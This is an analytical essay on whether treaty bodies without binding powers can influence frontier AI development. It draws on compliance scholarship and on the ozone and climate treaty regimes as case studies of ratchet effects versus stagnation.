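# Can treaty bodies without binding obligations steer frontier AI development?

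## What treaty bodies do and what "non-binding" means

A treaty body is a standing organ that states set up under a treaty to oversee it. The best-known kind is the conference of the parties (COP), a regular meeting of all the states that have joined the treaty. Other kinds include review procedures, in which governments report on their conduct and others comment, and committees of experts who serve in a personal capacity. Few of these bodies can order a state to do anything. The name "conference of the parties" goes back to a 1973 treaty on trade in endangered species, and for a long time most such conferences were held under environmental treaties. Rioseco, in *Conferences of the Parties beyond international environmental law* (2023), counts at least ten in other fields under treaties adopted since 2000, on subjects from cluster bombs to doping in sport.

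Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, and the main step is the training run, weeks or months of computation that produce a new model. A conference of diplomats has no power to forbid a training run, and it deals with governments, which are its members, rather than with companies. For a meeting in Geneva to change a training run in California or Hangzhou, it usually has to influence a government, which then has to influence the company.

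Older treaties also have the second gap. In *On Compliance*, the legal scholars Chayes and Chayes (1993) give the example of a duty to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent. The duty falls on the state, but the sulphur comes from power stations and cars, so the state needs a law, then detailed regulations, then officials with the skill and money to apply them.

### Three meanings of "without binding obligations"

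Sometimes "non-binding" means that an instrument is not law at all. In 2023, the G7 governments issued the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. A company that ignores the code breaks no international legal duty.

Some treaties are binding but impose only vague or procedural duties. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer legally requires its parties to take measures to protect the layer, but sets no numerical target or deadline. A procedural duty requires a state to file a report or submit a target, but not to achieve a particular result.

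Sometimes a treaty's duties are binding, but its supervising body can only make recommendations. The UN Convention against Corruption requires states to make bribing foreign officials a crime, but it gives its conference little authority beyond making recommendations.

Even a recommendation can have legal effects. In the four treaties that Rioseco studied, the conferences adopted their decisions by consensus. States regard these decisions as non-binding, and some of the decisions say they are not intended to add to states' obligations. Yet the UN's International Law Commission accepts that such decisions can bear on how to interpret a treaty, and tribunals have considered them as evidence. They can also raise what states expect of each other. The corruption treaty requires states to criminalise giving bribes to foreign officials, but makes it optional to criminalise the taking of bribes by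 those officials. Its conference later encouraged states to criminalise both. The conference on cluster munitions has no express power to write rules, but it adopted a 66-item action plan, and a progress report follows each of its meetings.

A few treaty bodies can bind states. Chayes and Chayes mention the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose safety rules can take effect by vote, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which used its power to interpret its founding agreement to settle whether loans could carry conditions. Ordinarily, though, states must consent to be bound. Wiersema notes in *The New International Law-Makers?* that a formal amendment binds only the states that agree to it.

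### How a framework convention works

Many of the treaties that matter here are framework conventions. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas's chapter on whether AI should have one, defines them as treaties in which states first agree on underspecified duties and machinery, then fill in the details through later protocols. The chapter draws heavily on Matz-Lück's *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools* (2009), which lists their usual features but warns that there is no legal definition or fixed model.

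The parent treaty normally sets aims, imposes general duties and creates a COP, with a secretariat to handle its paperwork. The duties, such as to take steps, develop policies or cooperate, bind states from the day the treaty enters into force, even if they are vague. Once the COP starts meeting, it organises reporting, sets up technical committees, debates the budget and, when enough states are willing, adopts a protocol with specific limits.

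A protocol is a separate treaty, so it binds only the states that ratify it, and in most cases only members of the parent convention may join. A government can therefore take part in the parent convention's conference for decades without accepting the protocol's limits. A protocol may have its own meeting or use the parent's. The Institut de Droit International's *Quinzième Commission* (2023) contrasts the ozone protocol, which has its own, with the Paris Agreement on climate, which uses the parent convention's COP. Some conventions are hybrids, such as the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which regulated shipments in detail from the start but left liability to a protocol.

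*Protocols for the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2000), published in the World Health Organization's journal, describes the premise of the framework-protocol approach as dividing obligations into smaller, more manageable pieces. States can start before the science is settled and avoid fixing a bad rule in a treaty that is very hard to amend. Matz-Lück argues, however, that framework conventions and protocols are not in themselves easier to negotiate or more flexible, because ordinary treaty law governs them like any other treaties. Villalobos and Maas also cite her for the point that states often choose a framework because they are already deadlocked, and the deadlock will still be there when talks on the protocol begin. Governments that want to do little can treat the general duty as the most they have to do, and at worst the result is an empty institution.

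Chayes and Chayes are more hopeful about the same vagueness. They say a loose agreement may be the start of increasingly serious attention to a problem. The text of a framework convention does not determine which of these outcomes will happen.

### Routes from a conference to a company

The simplest way a treaty body can influence AI development is by requiring governments to share information. A government that must report every year on which of its companies test their models for dangerous capabilities first has to ask them. Publishing the reports can also deter cheating, since Chayes and Chayes argue that a high chance of discovery makes a violation less worthwhile even when no penalty will follow.

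Governments also learn through treaty talks, and on the Chayes account they partly discover their own interests there. The American position on the Vienna Convention, for example, had to pass through the State, Commerce and Energy departments, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and several White House offices, and each had to work out what it thought about the ozone layer.

Peer pressure depends on the same people meeting repeatedly. Chayes and Chayes quote the trade lawyer Robert Hudec, who recalled that early meetings under the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, resembled a reunion of its drafters, who found a breach of the rules personally embarrassing. The effect presumably fades as delegations turn over.

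Domestic groups and courts can use an international norm against their own government. In a 1980s case that closely resembles the training-run problem, the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence, and Congress insisted that the tests respect the traditional reading of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Pentagon then set up a legal unit to check each proposed test against internal rules. No international body had ordered these checks. However, the rules were secret and no Soviet lawyer had seen them, so outsiders could hardly judge how much the checks constrained testing. The treaty was also binding, and a recommendation would presumably have given Congress a weaker basis for its demand.

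Markets can also create incentives to cooperate. IMF members that accept Article VIII of its founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international trade. The Fund doesn't directly reward members for accepting or punish them for declining. The political scientist Beth Simmons argued that governments accept anyway because investors then find their promises more believable. Insurers or large customers could have a similar effect in AI if they came to expect the tests that a treaty body recommends, but that is speculation.

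The last route is hardening, in which legislators or treaty negotiators turn a voluntary or vague norm into binding law. If the law is domestic, national regulators and courts enforce it, and the treaty body's own lack of powers then matters little. Hardening can eventually give an official the power to stop a training run.

### Managers and enforcers

Scholars have disagreed for decades about how much this achieves when a state would rather do something else. Chayes and Chayes founded what their critics call the managerial school. They assume that states generally try to keep their treaties, though they admit that no statistics could prove it. Their reasons are that bureaucracies follow rules by habit, recalculating every decision takes time and effort, and states helped write the terms. On this view, deliberate defiance is rare, and most breaches come from ambiguous wording, a lack of money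 or staff to comply, or the time that social and economic change takes. They recommend clearer rules, technical help, openness and a lot of discussion. A body without sanctions can supply all of these.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance with treaties is high but argue that this shows little. In their example, a school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt the local orchestras. She finds very few mistakes at concerts in a district that has lost three quarters of its rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras had switched to easier pieces. States can likewise choose easy treaties, so a better measure is what the paper calls depth, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The SALT II arms agreement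 of 1979 looks shallow by that measure, since by the paper's account its limits left room for a 50 to 70 percent increase in nuclear weapons.

They support this with a small model of two countries whose tariffs both stand at 100 percent. The temptation to cheat grows faster than the gains from cooperating, so deeper cuts need harsher retaliation. Two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation can protect a cut of only about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern illustrates the enforcement view that a weak body can hold states to easy promises but will fail as the promises get harder.

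Both camps cite oil tankers as evidence. Between 1954 and 1978 an international regime limited how much oil ships could discharge, with little success. Negotiators then switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school attributes this to easier inspection, since an inspector can see a tank but can rarely catch a discharge. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Both explanations are probably needed. It also matters that port authorities did the detaining, rather than the maritime organisation that hosted the talks. A treaty body with no powers may still have an effect if an authority that has them acts on its standards.

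The evidence for the enforcement view is also limited. The deep arms cuts at the end of the Cold War had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues largely set them aside because the Soviet system was collapsing, which is fair but leaves fewer cases to judge by. They also concede that new technology, changing prices, new ideas and domestic political change have done more for cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. This helps the case for weak treaties, because commitments can tighten without punishment if compliance gets easier.

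### Compliance, effect and the selection problem

A compliance rate is poor evidence of a treaty's effect. Suppose twenty countries join a treaty under which they must require companies to test large AI models for safety before release. Five years later, nineteen of them require the tests, so compliance is 95 percent. But all nineteen already had the rule when they joined and would have kept it without the treaty, and the twentieth never adopted it. The treaty's counterfactual effect, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, is zero.

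Suppose another twenty countries join a tougher treaty that requires an independent examiner to approve each training run in advance. After five years, ten comply, but only three would have done so without the treaty. Compliance is only 50 percent, but the treaty has changed the law in seven countries.

Comparing members with outsiders does not make the compliance rate a good measure of a treaty's effect. Suppose ten of the forty countries outside the testing treaty, or 25 percent, require tests. In this example, the whole gap between that and the members' 95 percent comes from which countries chose to join. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares this selection problem to a drug trial in which patients decide whether to take the drug, so nobody can separate the drug's effect from the condition that led them to choose it.

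Von Stein studied the IMF promise not to restrict payments, using data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted this promise, Article VIII, restricted payments in about 26 percent of the yearly observations, compared with about 76 percent for the others, a gap of 50 percentage points. Simmons, controlling for the differences she could measure, had put the treaty's effect at up to 27 points. Von Stein noticed that much of the change came before signing, when the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent. The IMF had been urging countries to remove restrictions first and sign afterwards. After a statistical correction for unmeasured causes, such as a government's general commitment to open markets, she concluded that the legal promise had little effect of its own.

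Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, put her revised figure at 13 points and criticized the method behind it. When they compared signatories with similar non-signatories, they found an effect close to the original 27. They also argued that a treaty can screen and constrain at once, because a government that intends to comply may later be tempted not to and hold back because of its promise. If a country reforms its rules to qualify for a treaty, the treaty has arguably changed that country before it signs.

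Later work has mostly complicated the picture. A matching study by Warren and co-authors found that the effect of the same IMF promise depends on partisan shifts in the government that has to keep it. Simmons, in a review of the field, writes that almost all studies of treaty influence face serious selection problems and that the available remedies are highly imperfect. Since these problems arise even for a treaty with a clear rule and thirty years of data, estimates for vaguer commitments deserve at least as much doubt.

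### Telling a ratchet from stagnation

A ratchet effect exists when commitments or conduct become stricter over successive rounds and states seldom reverse them. Stagnation means that meetings and reports continue while commitments and conduct stay where they would have been without the treaty body. Telling the two apart takes evidence on whether commitments tightened over more than one round and then held, whether governments or companies changed what they did, and whether they would have done so anyway.

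The last is the hardest to establish. Downs and colleagues suggest using either conditions on the day of signing or the rate of change in the years before it as a rough baseline. If emissions of some gas fell by 2 percent a year both before and after a treaty, the treaty body has shown no effect by the second baseline, even if every party met its target. Similar countries that stayed outside the treaty can also serve as a baseline, though the selection problem applies. Tougher wording with no change in conduct also counts as stagnation, though it can be an early stage of improvement, and it may take a few more years of data to tell.

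A treaty body can also be useful without tightening commitments over time. If states' conduct would have worsened without it but instead stayed level, the body had an effect. The right date to start measuring that effect is often before signature, since states that intend to join may change their behaviour during negotiations.

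## The ozone convention, a framework that led to binding limits

The ozone treaties are the clearest example of a ratchet effect in environmental law. In the first, signed in 1985, governments agreed to study the ozone layer and take unspecified measures to protect it, but the treaty required no cuts. From 1996 a second treaty barred developed countries from making or importing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, apart from a few exempted uses. It therefore matters which treaty was responsible for the fall in CFC use.

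### From cooperation to cuts

Scientists warned in the early 1970s that CFCs could thin the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) traces the diplomacy to a World Plan of Action in 1977 and treaty talks launched by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) in 1981. By then, the United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans, in 1978, and the European Community had capped its capacity to produce two of them. The cap left its factories plenty of room to increase production, and the Community later called these early controls "of limited effect" in its *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (1991).

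In the talks, each side proposed its existing policy as the rule for everyone. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a spray-can ban, while the Community wanted a production cap. They could not agree on either, so they signed a treaty that set no limits, much as one would expect from Matz-Lück's account of deadlock and framework conventions.

On 22 March 1985 governments adopted that treaty, the *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*. It gives its parties a general duty to protect the layer and commits them to cooperate on research, monitoring and data exchange. In a separate resolution, governments asked UNEP to keep working towards a protocol, with 1987 as the target. Two months later, three British scientists reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen steeply, a loss soon known as the ozone hole.

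Governments signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* on 16 September 1987. It froze developed countries' consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then required cuts of 20 percent from mid-1993 and 50 percent from mid-1998. The 50 percent cut would apply unless two thirds of the parties voting, representing two thirds of the parties' consumption of these gases, decided otherwise, so a deadlock would have left it in place. Developing countries got a ten-year grace period.

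The parties then tightened the schedule twice within five years, before even the first of the original cuts had fallen due.

| Agreed at | Limit on the five CFCs in developed countries, compared with 1986 |
|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | None |
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from mid-1989, 20% cut from mid-1993, 50% cut from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut from 1995, 85% cut from 1997, zero from 2000 |
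| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut from 1994, zero from 1996 |

The limit on halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, tightened from a freeze to a full phase-out by 1994. Developing countries had to end CFC use by 2010. The list of controlled substances also grew. The London meeting added ten more CFCs and two solvents, and Copenhagen added the pesticide methyl bromide and the HCFCs, which industry was using as a milder replacement for CFCs. In 2016, at Kigali, the parties added HFCs, which do not harm ozone but strongly warm the climate.

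The Vienna Convention's conference of the parties had no part in producing the Montreal Protocol. The convention entered into force in September 1988, a year after the Protocol was signed, and its parties first met in 1989. Diplomats negotiated both agreements under UNEP. The convention contributed an agreed statement of the problem, a legal framework for a protocol and a mandate to continue negotiating. Even that contribution is hard to measure, because UNEP might have kept the talks going without a convention.

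### How the Protocol tightens

The Protocol requires the parties to review its controls at least every four years, using assessments by expert panels. One panel covers atmospheric science, another covers effects on health and the environment, and the third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, covers substitutes and their costs. Hundreds of scientists wrote or reviewed the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), which NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, hosts online. NOAA's timetable shows a second draft due in January, outside review in April and a week-long meeting in Geneva in July to settle the summary. The panels can tell governments what a faster phase-out would achieve and whether industry could manage it, but they don't set limits.

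The parties change limits through a procedure called adjustment. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the annual meeting of the parties. The parties must first seek consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. It normally takes effect six months after the formal notice.

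An amendment text from the Ozone Secretariat shows that the two-thirds majority originally had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which gave the heaviest users of CFCs most of the blocking power. The double majority replaced this rule and gave developing countries as a group a veto.

The parties have apparently never used the vote. In July 2026 the head of the secretariat said a vote on a committee's membership would be the first under the Protocol, and the parties then settled the membership without voting. The possibility of being outvoted may still have made holdouts more willing to compromise, though nobody can observe that directly.

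Adjustments to the Protocol take effect quickly. The parties agreed the London adjustments on 29 June 1990, and the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) records that they entered into force on 7 March 1991. Another set, from December 1995, took eight months, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). But adjustments work only for substances the Protocol already controls. Controlling a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Ten years after the Kigali Amendment on HFCs was adopted, 25 of the Protocol's 198 parties had not ratified it.

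The London meeting also created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. The World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch* lists the World Bank and three UN agencies among those that carry out the fund's projects. Donors promised $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Governments still bargain over the fund's size. In May 2026 the technology panel estimated that the fund would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion for 2027–2029, which several donors said was too high. The Ozone Secretariat reported that the parties settled in November on $695 million, nearly half of it left over from earlier years.

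Finally, the Protocol restricts trade with states that have not joined. Parties had to stop importing controlled substances from non-parties in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993, and they later restricted products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-party could avoid the bans by showing that it followed the limits. Parties can also face trade restrictions. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs, the first such suspension under the Protocol.

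### Rival explanations

A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont alone made about a quarter. Bargaining with a few firms is easier than changing the habits of millions of drivers or farmers. But the same firms dominated the market from the first warnings in 1974 until 1987, and production was growing again by the mid-1980s. This suggests that having few producers was not enough to make a convention succeed without a protocol. The frontier AI industry is also concentrated, but on this evidence concentration makes limits easier to enforce and doesn't make anyone adopt them.

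The availability of substitutes is a stronger candidate. If it explains the whole success, companies would have switched as soon as it was cheap, and a convention without limits would have looked successful without having had any effect. That explanation works fairly well for spray cans, since pumps and other propellants were easy to find, but not for refrigeration. DuPont cut back its search for alternatives around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and told regulators in 1986 that it could have substitutes in about five years if the market would pay for them. The prospect of binding limits created that market. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives much of the credit to the technology panel, where engineers from the companies that used CFCs worked out how quickly each use could end. A convention could set up such a panel without any limits, but the companies would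 have less reason to share what they know.

DuPont, whose change of position is sometimes described as the turning point, came out in favour of some international limit in 1986, when it already faced possible regulation at home and wanted foreign competitors under the same rules. On 4 March 1988, nearly six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, its chairman was still telling American senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. A NASA-led panel then reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. A company may therefore go further than a treaty requires, but DuPont did so when a treaty was already signed and stricter rules were likely. A company would have much less reason to move first under a convention with no protocol expected.

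Public alarm over the ozone hole only partly explains why governments that had signed a treaty without binding limits in March 1985 signed one with binding limits thirty months later. When negotiators met in Montreal, scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole, and the decisive measurements came out two weeks after the signing. The discovery of the hole probably does more to explain the later agreements in London and Copenhagen. On this account, a framework convention may go unused for years until a shock makes it useful, and it remains unused if no shock comes or if the shock comes too late for the damage to be repaired.

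The United States had an economic reason to lead. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and, even if no other country joined, bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over more than a century. Given those estimates, the government had little need for a treaty to act. If this explanation is right, then without a binding protocol the United States and a few similar countries would still have made cuts, while production elsewhere would have continued or expanded.

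In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett attributes the Protocol's success mainly to its trade restrictions. Without them, a country that stayed out could have benefited from a repaired ozone layer while its factories took over the business that members gave up. The bans closed members' markets to such countries and cut off their supplies. The bans were also credible, because members protected their own industries by enforcing them. A ban by five small countries would hurt mainly those five, but once most of the world takes part, staying out becomes worse than joining. The Protocol therefore could not enter into force until at least eleven states with two thirds of world consumption had ratified it. The climate treaties have no equivalent trade restrictions. Barrett's argument implies that a convention without a protocol will attract almost everyone and change very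 little, since members give up nothing by joining. The Vienna Convention has 198 parties, the same number as the Protocol, so the number of members is a poor guide to what a treaty achieves.

The trade bans and the fund arrived so close together that their effects are hard to separate. China and India joined only after the money was offered, which suggests the bans alone did not persuade them. Downs and colleagues could count the bans as support for the enforcement view, while Chayes and Chayes could cite against it the fund and the decades that passed before the parties suspended anyone's trade.

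Some economists doubt that even the Protocol did much at first. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), found that the reductions countries made in the late 1980s were consistent with what each would have chosen on its own, so the treaty may have formalized cuts that would have happened anyway. But the period they studied includes the two years after the signing, when companies were preparing for the limits. The argument is also much less plausible for the later rounds, which eliminated CFCs in countries that had been planning to use more of them.

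Nitrous oxide also destroys ozone. In July 2026 Lesotho called it the last such substance that the Protocol does not control, then withdrew its request for the panels to study it further. The panels, the fund and the trade rules are all available, but much of the gas comes from fertilised fields, so it has many producers, and fertiliser has no drop-in substitute. Whether these tools work seems to depend on the kind of problem they are applied to.

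The ozone case supports a fairly narrow claim about weak treaties. The framework stage helped governments write a binding treaty quickly once enough of them wanted one. The large cuts came under binding rules, or from companies that expected such rules, so the case does not show that a convention alone would have achieved them. It also cannot show that a framework usually leads to a protocol, because it is only one example, and people remember it because it went well.

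### Recovery, and the uses without limits

By November 2026 the parties had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The last full scientific assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives these dates and adds that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the ozone hole appeared. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of December. Its scientists told the parties in late 2025 that chlorine and bromine from the controlled gases were still declining, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 6 November 2025*.

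The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributed the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds around Antarctica. It also quoted a NASA veteran's estimate that the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the levels of ozone-depleting chemicals present in 2000.

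HFCs are also declining under their own binding schedule. World production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all parties met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

The Protocol never limited ozone-depleting substances used as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape into the air, as Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. They also expected this use to shrink. Instead, it grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 percent now escapes, according to the study's figures in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, the leaks would delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years. The parties discussed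 feedstocks in November 2025, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported no agreement. The same governments, advised by the same panels, have ended nearly all the production they agreed to limit, while exempted production has more than doubled. This comparison between CFCs and feedstocks is rough, because demand for plastics and newer refrigerants accounts for some of the growth.

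## The climate conferences and the Paris Agreement's cycle of pledges

The climate treaties began much like the ozone treaties, with a framework convention in 1992 and a protocol with binding limits five years later. Governments then largely gave up on binding limits, and since 2015 they have relied on the Paris Agreement, under which each country chooses its own target and has to explain it to the others. No other treaty has tested this approach, known as pledge and review, on the same scale.

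### From binding targets to pledges

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments adopted in May 1992, aims to keep greenhouse gases in the atmosphere below a dangerous level. Developed countries promised policies aimed at returning their emissions to 1990 levels, but the wording was so loose that no country could really breach it. The convention's Conference of the Parties (COP) first met in Berlin in 1995. Its members have never agreed on a voting rule, so it works by consensus, and a few determined countries can block a decision.

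The Berlin meeting concluded that the convention's promises were too weak and began talks on a protocol. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, developed countries accepted binding emissions targets averaging about 5 percent below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty of that kind. President Clinton signed the Protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

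Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30 percent penalty. But countries negotiated their own targets for the next period and could refuse to have one, so the penalty was a fairly weak deterrent. Canada's emissions were far above its target when it announced in 2011 that it was leaving. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but took no target for the second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that created that period entered into force on the period's last day.

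*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) nonetheless found that all 36 countries that took part fully had complied on paper, nine of them by using credits to cover emissions above their targets. Much of this was easy, because emissions in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed along with its economies before the Kyoto conference. This fits the argument by Downs and colleagues that compliance can be high because the commitments are easy to meet. *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) did find that binding targets cut domestic emissions by about 7 percent. However, the emissions caused by what those countries consumed did not fall, because they imported more carbon-intensive goods from countries without targets.

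Governments meant to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol at Copenhagen in 2009. Instead, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a short political accord in the last hours. Several countries objected, so the conference took note of the accord without adopting it. The accord invited countries to list their own targets by the end of January 2010. The United States and China did, though neither had accepted a binding limit under Kyoto.

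States moved away from binding targets largely because they could not agree on whom to bind. China had overtaken the United States as the largest emitter, so a treaty that bound only rich countries would have missed most of the problem. But China and India would not accept a treaty that bound everyone equally, and the US Senate would not accept one that exempted them. Letting countries make their own pledges brought everyone in, but the conference gave up control over what they promised. In the last hours at Paris, American lawyers noticed that the final text said developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets. The organisers changed the word to "should", because a binding target would probably have needed the Senate's consent.

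### How the Paris cycle works

The Paris Agreement aims to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Every five years, each party must submit a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). Parties have binding procedural obligations to submit the pledge and to pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving it, but they are not legally bound to achieve it. A country may promise an absolute cut in emissions, slower emissions growth or a target conditional on foreign funding. According to the *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025), a page from the UNFCCC secretariat, the parties only "encouraged" one another to set economy-wide targets when they prepared for the latest round.

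Under the Paris Agreement, each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the last. The drafters used "shall" where they wanted a clear duty, so most lawyers read "will" as a strong expectation. A party may revise its pledge at any time to raise it, and the text does not expressly forbid lowering it.

Every two years the parties report their emissions and their progress towards their targets. Expert teams check these reports for accuracy and completeness, but they are not allowed to judge whether a target is adequate. Other governments can then question the reporting country in an open session. The first reports were due at the end of 2024, and by mid-April 2025 the secretariat had received over 100, covering about three quarters of global emissions, according to UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025).

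The global stocktake, also held every five years, compares the parties' collective progress with the temperature goals but does not assess individual countries. The first ended in Dubai in December 2023 with a call to move away from fossil fuels in energy systems, and countries were supposed to take that result into account in their 2035 pledges.

A committee of twelve experts oversees compliance. The treaty requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It can open a case on its own initiative when a country fails to submit a pledge or a report, but it cannot examine whether the pledge was weak or whether the country kept it. At most, it can recommend a plan of action or publish a finding that a document is missing.

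The Paris Agreement's supporters expected its cycle of pledges to have a ratchet effect. Countries would start with promises they found comfortable, see that others were acting and that the costs were lower than they had feared, and promise more five years later.

### Have the pledges tightened?

The 2035 pledges were due on 10 February 2025. According to Dunne's *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges* (2025), only 13 of 195 parties met the deadline, and those that missed it produced 83 percent of global emissions. The number of parties with new pledges had reached 113 by 9 November 2025, according to UNFCCC's *Message to parties and observers NDC synthesis report update*, and 163 a year later, according to a draft decision, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). So the binding duty to submit a pledge eventually got most parties to do so,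 even though the only consequence of ignoring it was some embarrassment.

The pledges fall far short of what the 1.5°C goal requires. If countries carry them out, global emissions in 2035 will be 6 percent below 2019 levels, or 9 percent if the conditions attached to some pledges are also met, according to UN figures in Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). Limiting warming to 1.5°C requires a cut of about 60 percent. A year earlier, the UN had projected a 12 percent cut, according to IISD (2025), a research institute that follows the negotiations. The United States then left the Agreement, and the UN removed the American pledge from the count.

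Each year, UNEP's Emissions Gap Report compares countries' pledges with the emissions cuts needed to limit warming. The 2026 edition projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their latest pledges in full, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). In the 2015 edition, published just before the Paris conference, UNEP expected the first set of pledges to lead to roughly 3 to 3.5°C of warming.

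Climate Action Tracker, which published *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), has made similar projections since before the Paris Agreement, and they make it easier to see when the improvement came.

| Projection made in | Warming by 2100 under current policies | Warming by 2100 if countries meet their medium-term targets |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | 3.6°C | 2.7°C |
| November 2021 | 2.7°C | 2.4°C |
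| November 2026 | 2.7°C | 2.6°C |

Between 2015 and 2021, projected warming under actual policies fell by 0.9°C. Pledges also tightened, in what looks like a small ratchet effect. For the second round, around 2021, the European Union raised its 2030 target from a 40 percent cut in emissions to 55 percent, and the United States promised to halve its emissions by 2030. UNEP estimated at the time that the new pledges lowered projected 2030 emissions by about 7.5 percent.

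Climate Action Tracker describes climate action as essentially stalled for five years, with progress in some countries cancelled out by reversals in others. It found that the 2035 pledges did not improve the outlook. It puts the effect of the American exit at 0.06–0.07°C, which is only part of the worsening since 2021. By September 2025, only 13 countries, with less than 1 percent of global emissions between them, had updated their 2030 targets, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*.

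Small changes in these projections deserve little weight. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) put projected warming under current policies at 2.8°C, down from 3.1°C a year earlier, but about a third of the drop came from a change in UNEP's method, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. The methods have changed several times since 2015, so the figures for that year are only roughly comparable with today's.

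A new pledge can also count as progression without requiring much new action. China's 2035 pledge was its first to promise an absolute cut in emissions across the whole economy, by 7 to 10 percent from their peak. This was a stricter kind of target than its earlier ones, but many analysts expected China to meet it with existing policies.

### The agreement or the solar panels?

Emissions growth has slowed from 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 percent a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). If the baseline is the growth rate before the agreement was signed, as Downs and colleagues suggested, Paris coincided with a large change in conduct. But emissions have not clearly stopped growing. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion, according to the UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair's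 *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, the UN's climate chief, Stiell (2026), gives the treaties most of the credit for lowering projected warming. He writes that the world would be heading for well over 4°C without UN cooperation, compared with about 2.6°C if countries carry out all their current pledges. This comparison overstates the Agreement's effect because it starts from the high end of the projections made before Paris and ends with a figure that assumes every government will fulfil its pledges. Before Paris, Climate Action Tracker already expected 3.6°C from existing policies. Comparing that with the current projection from existing policies gives an improvement of about 0.9°C, some of which is due to cheaper technology.

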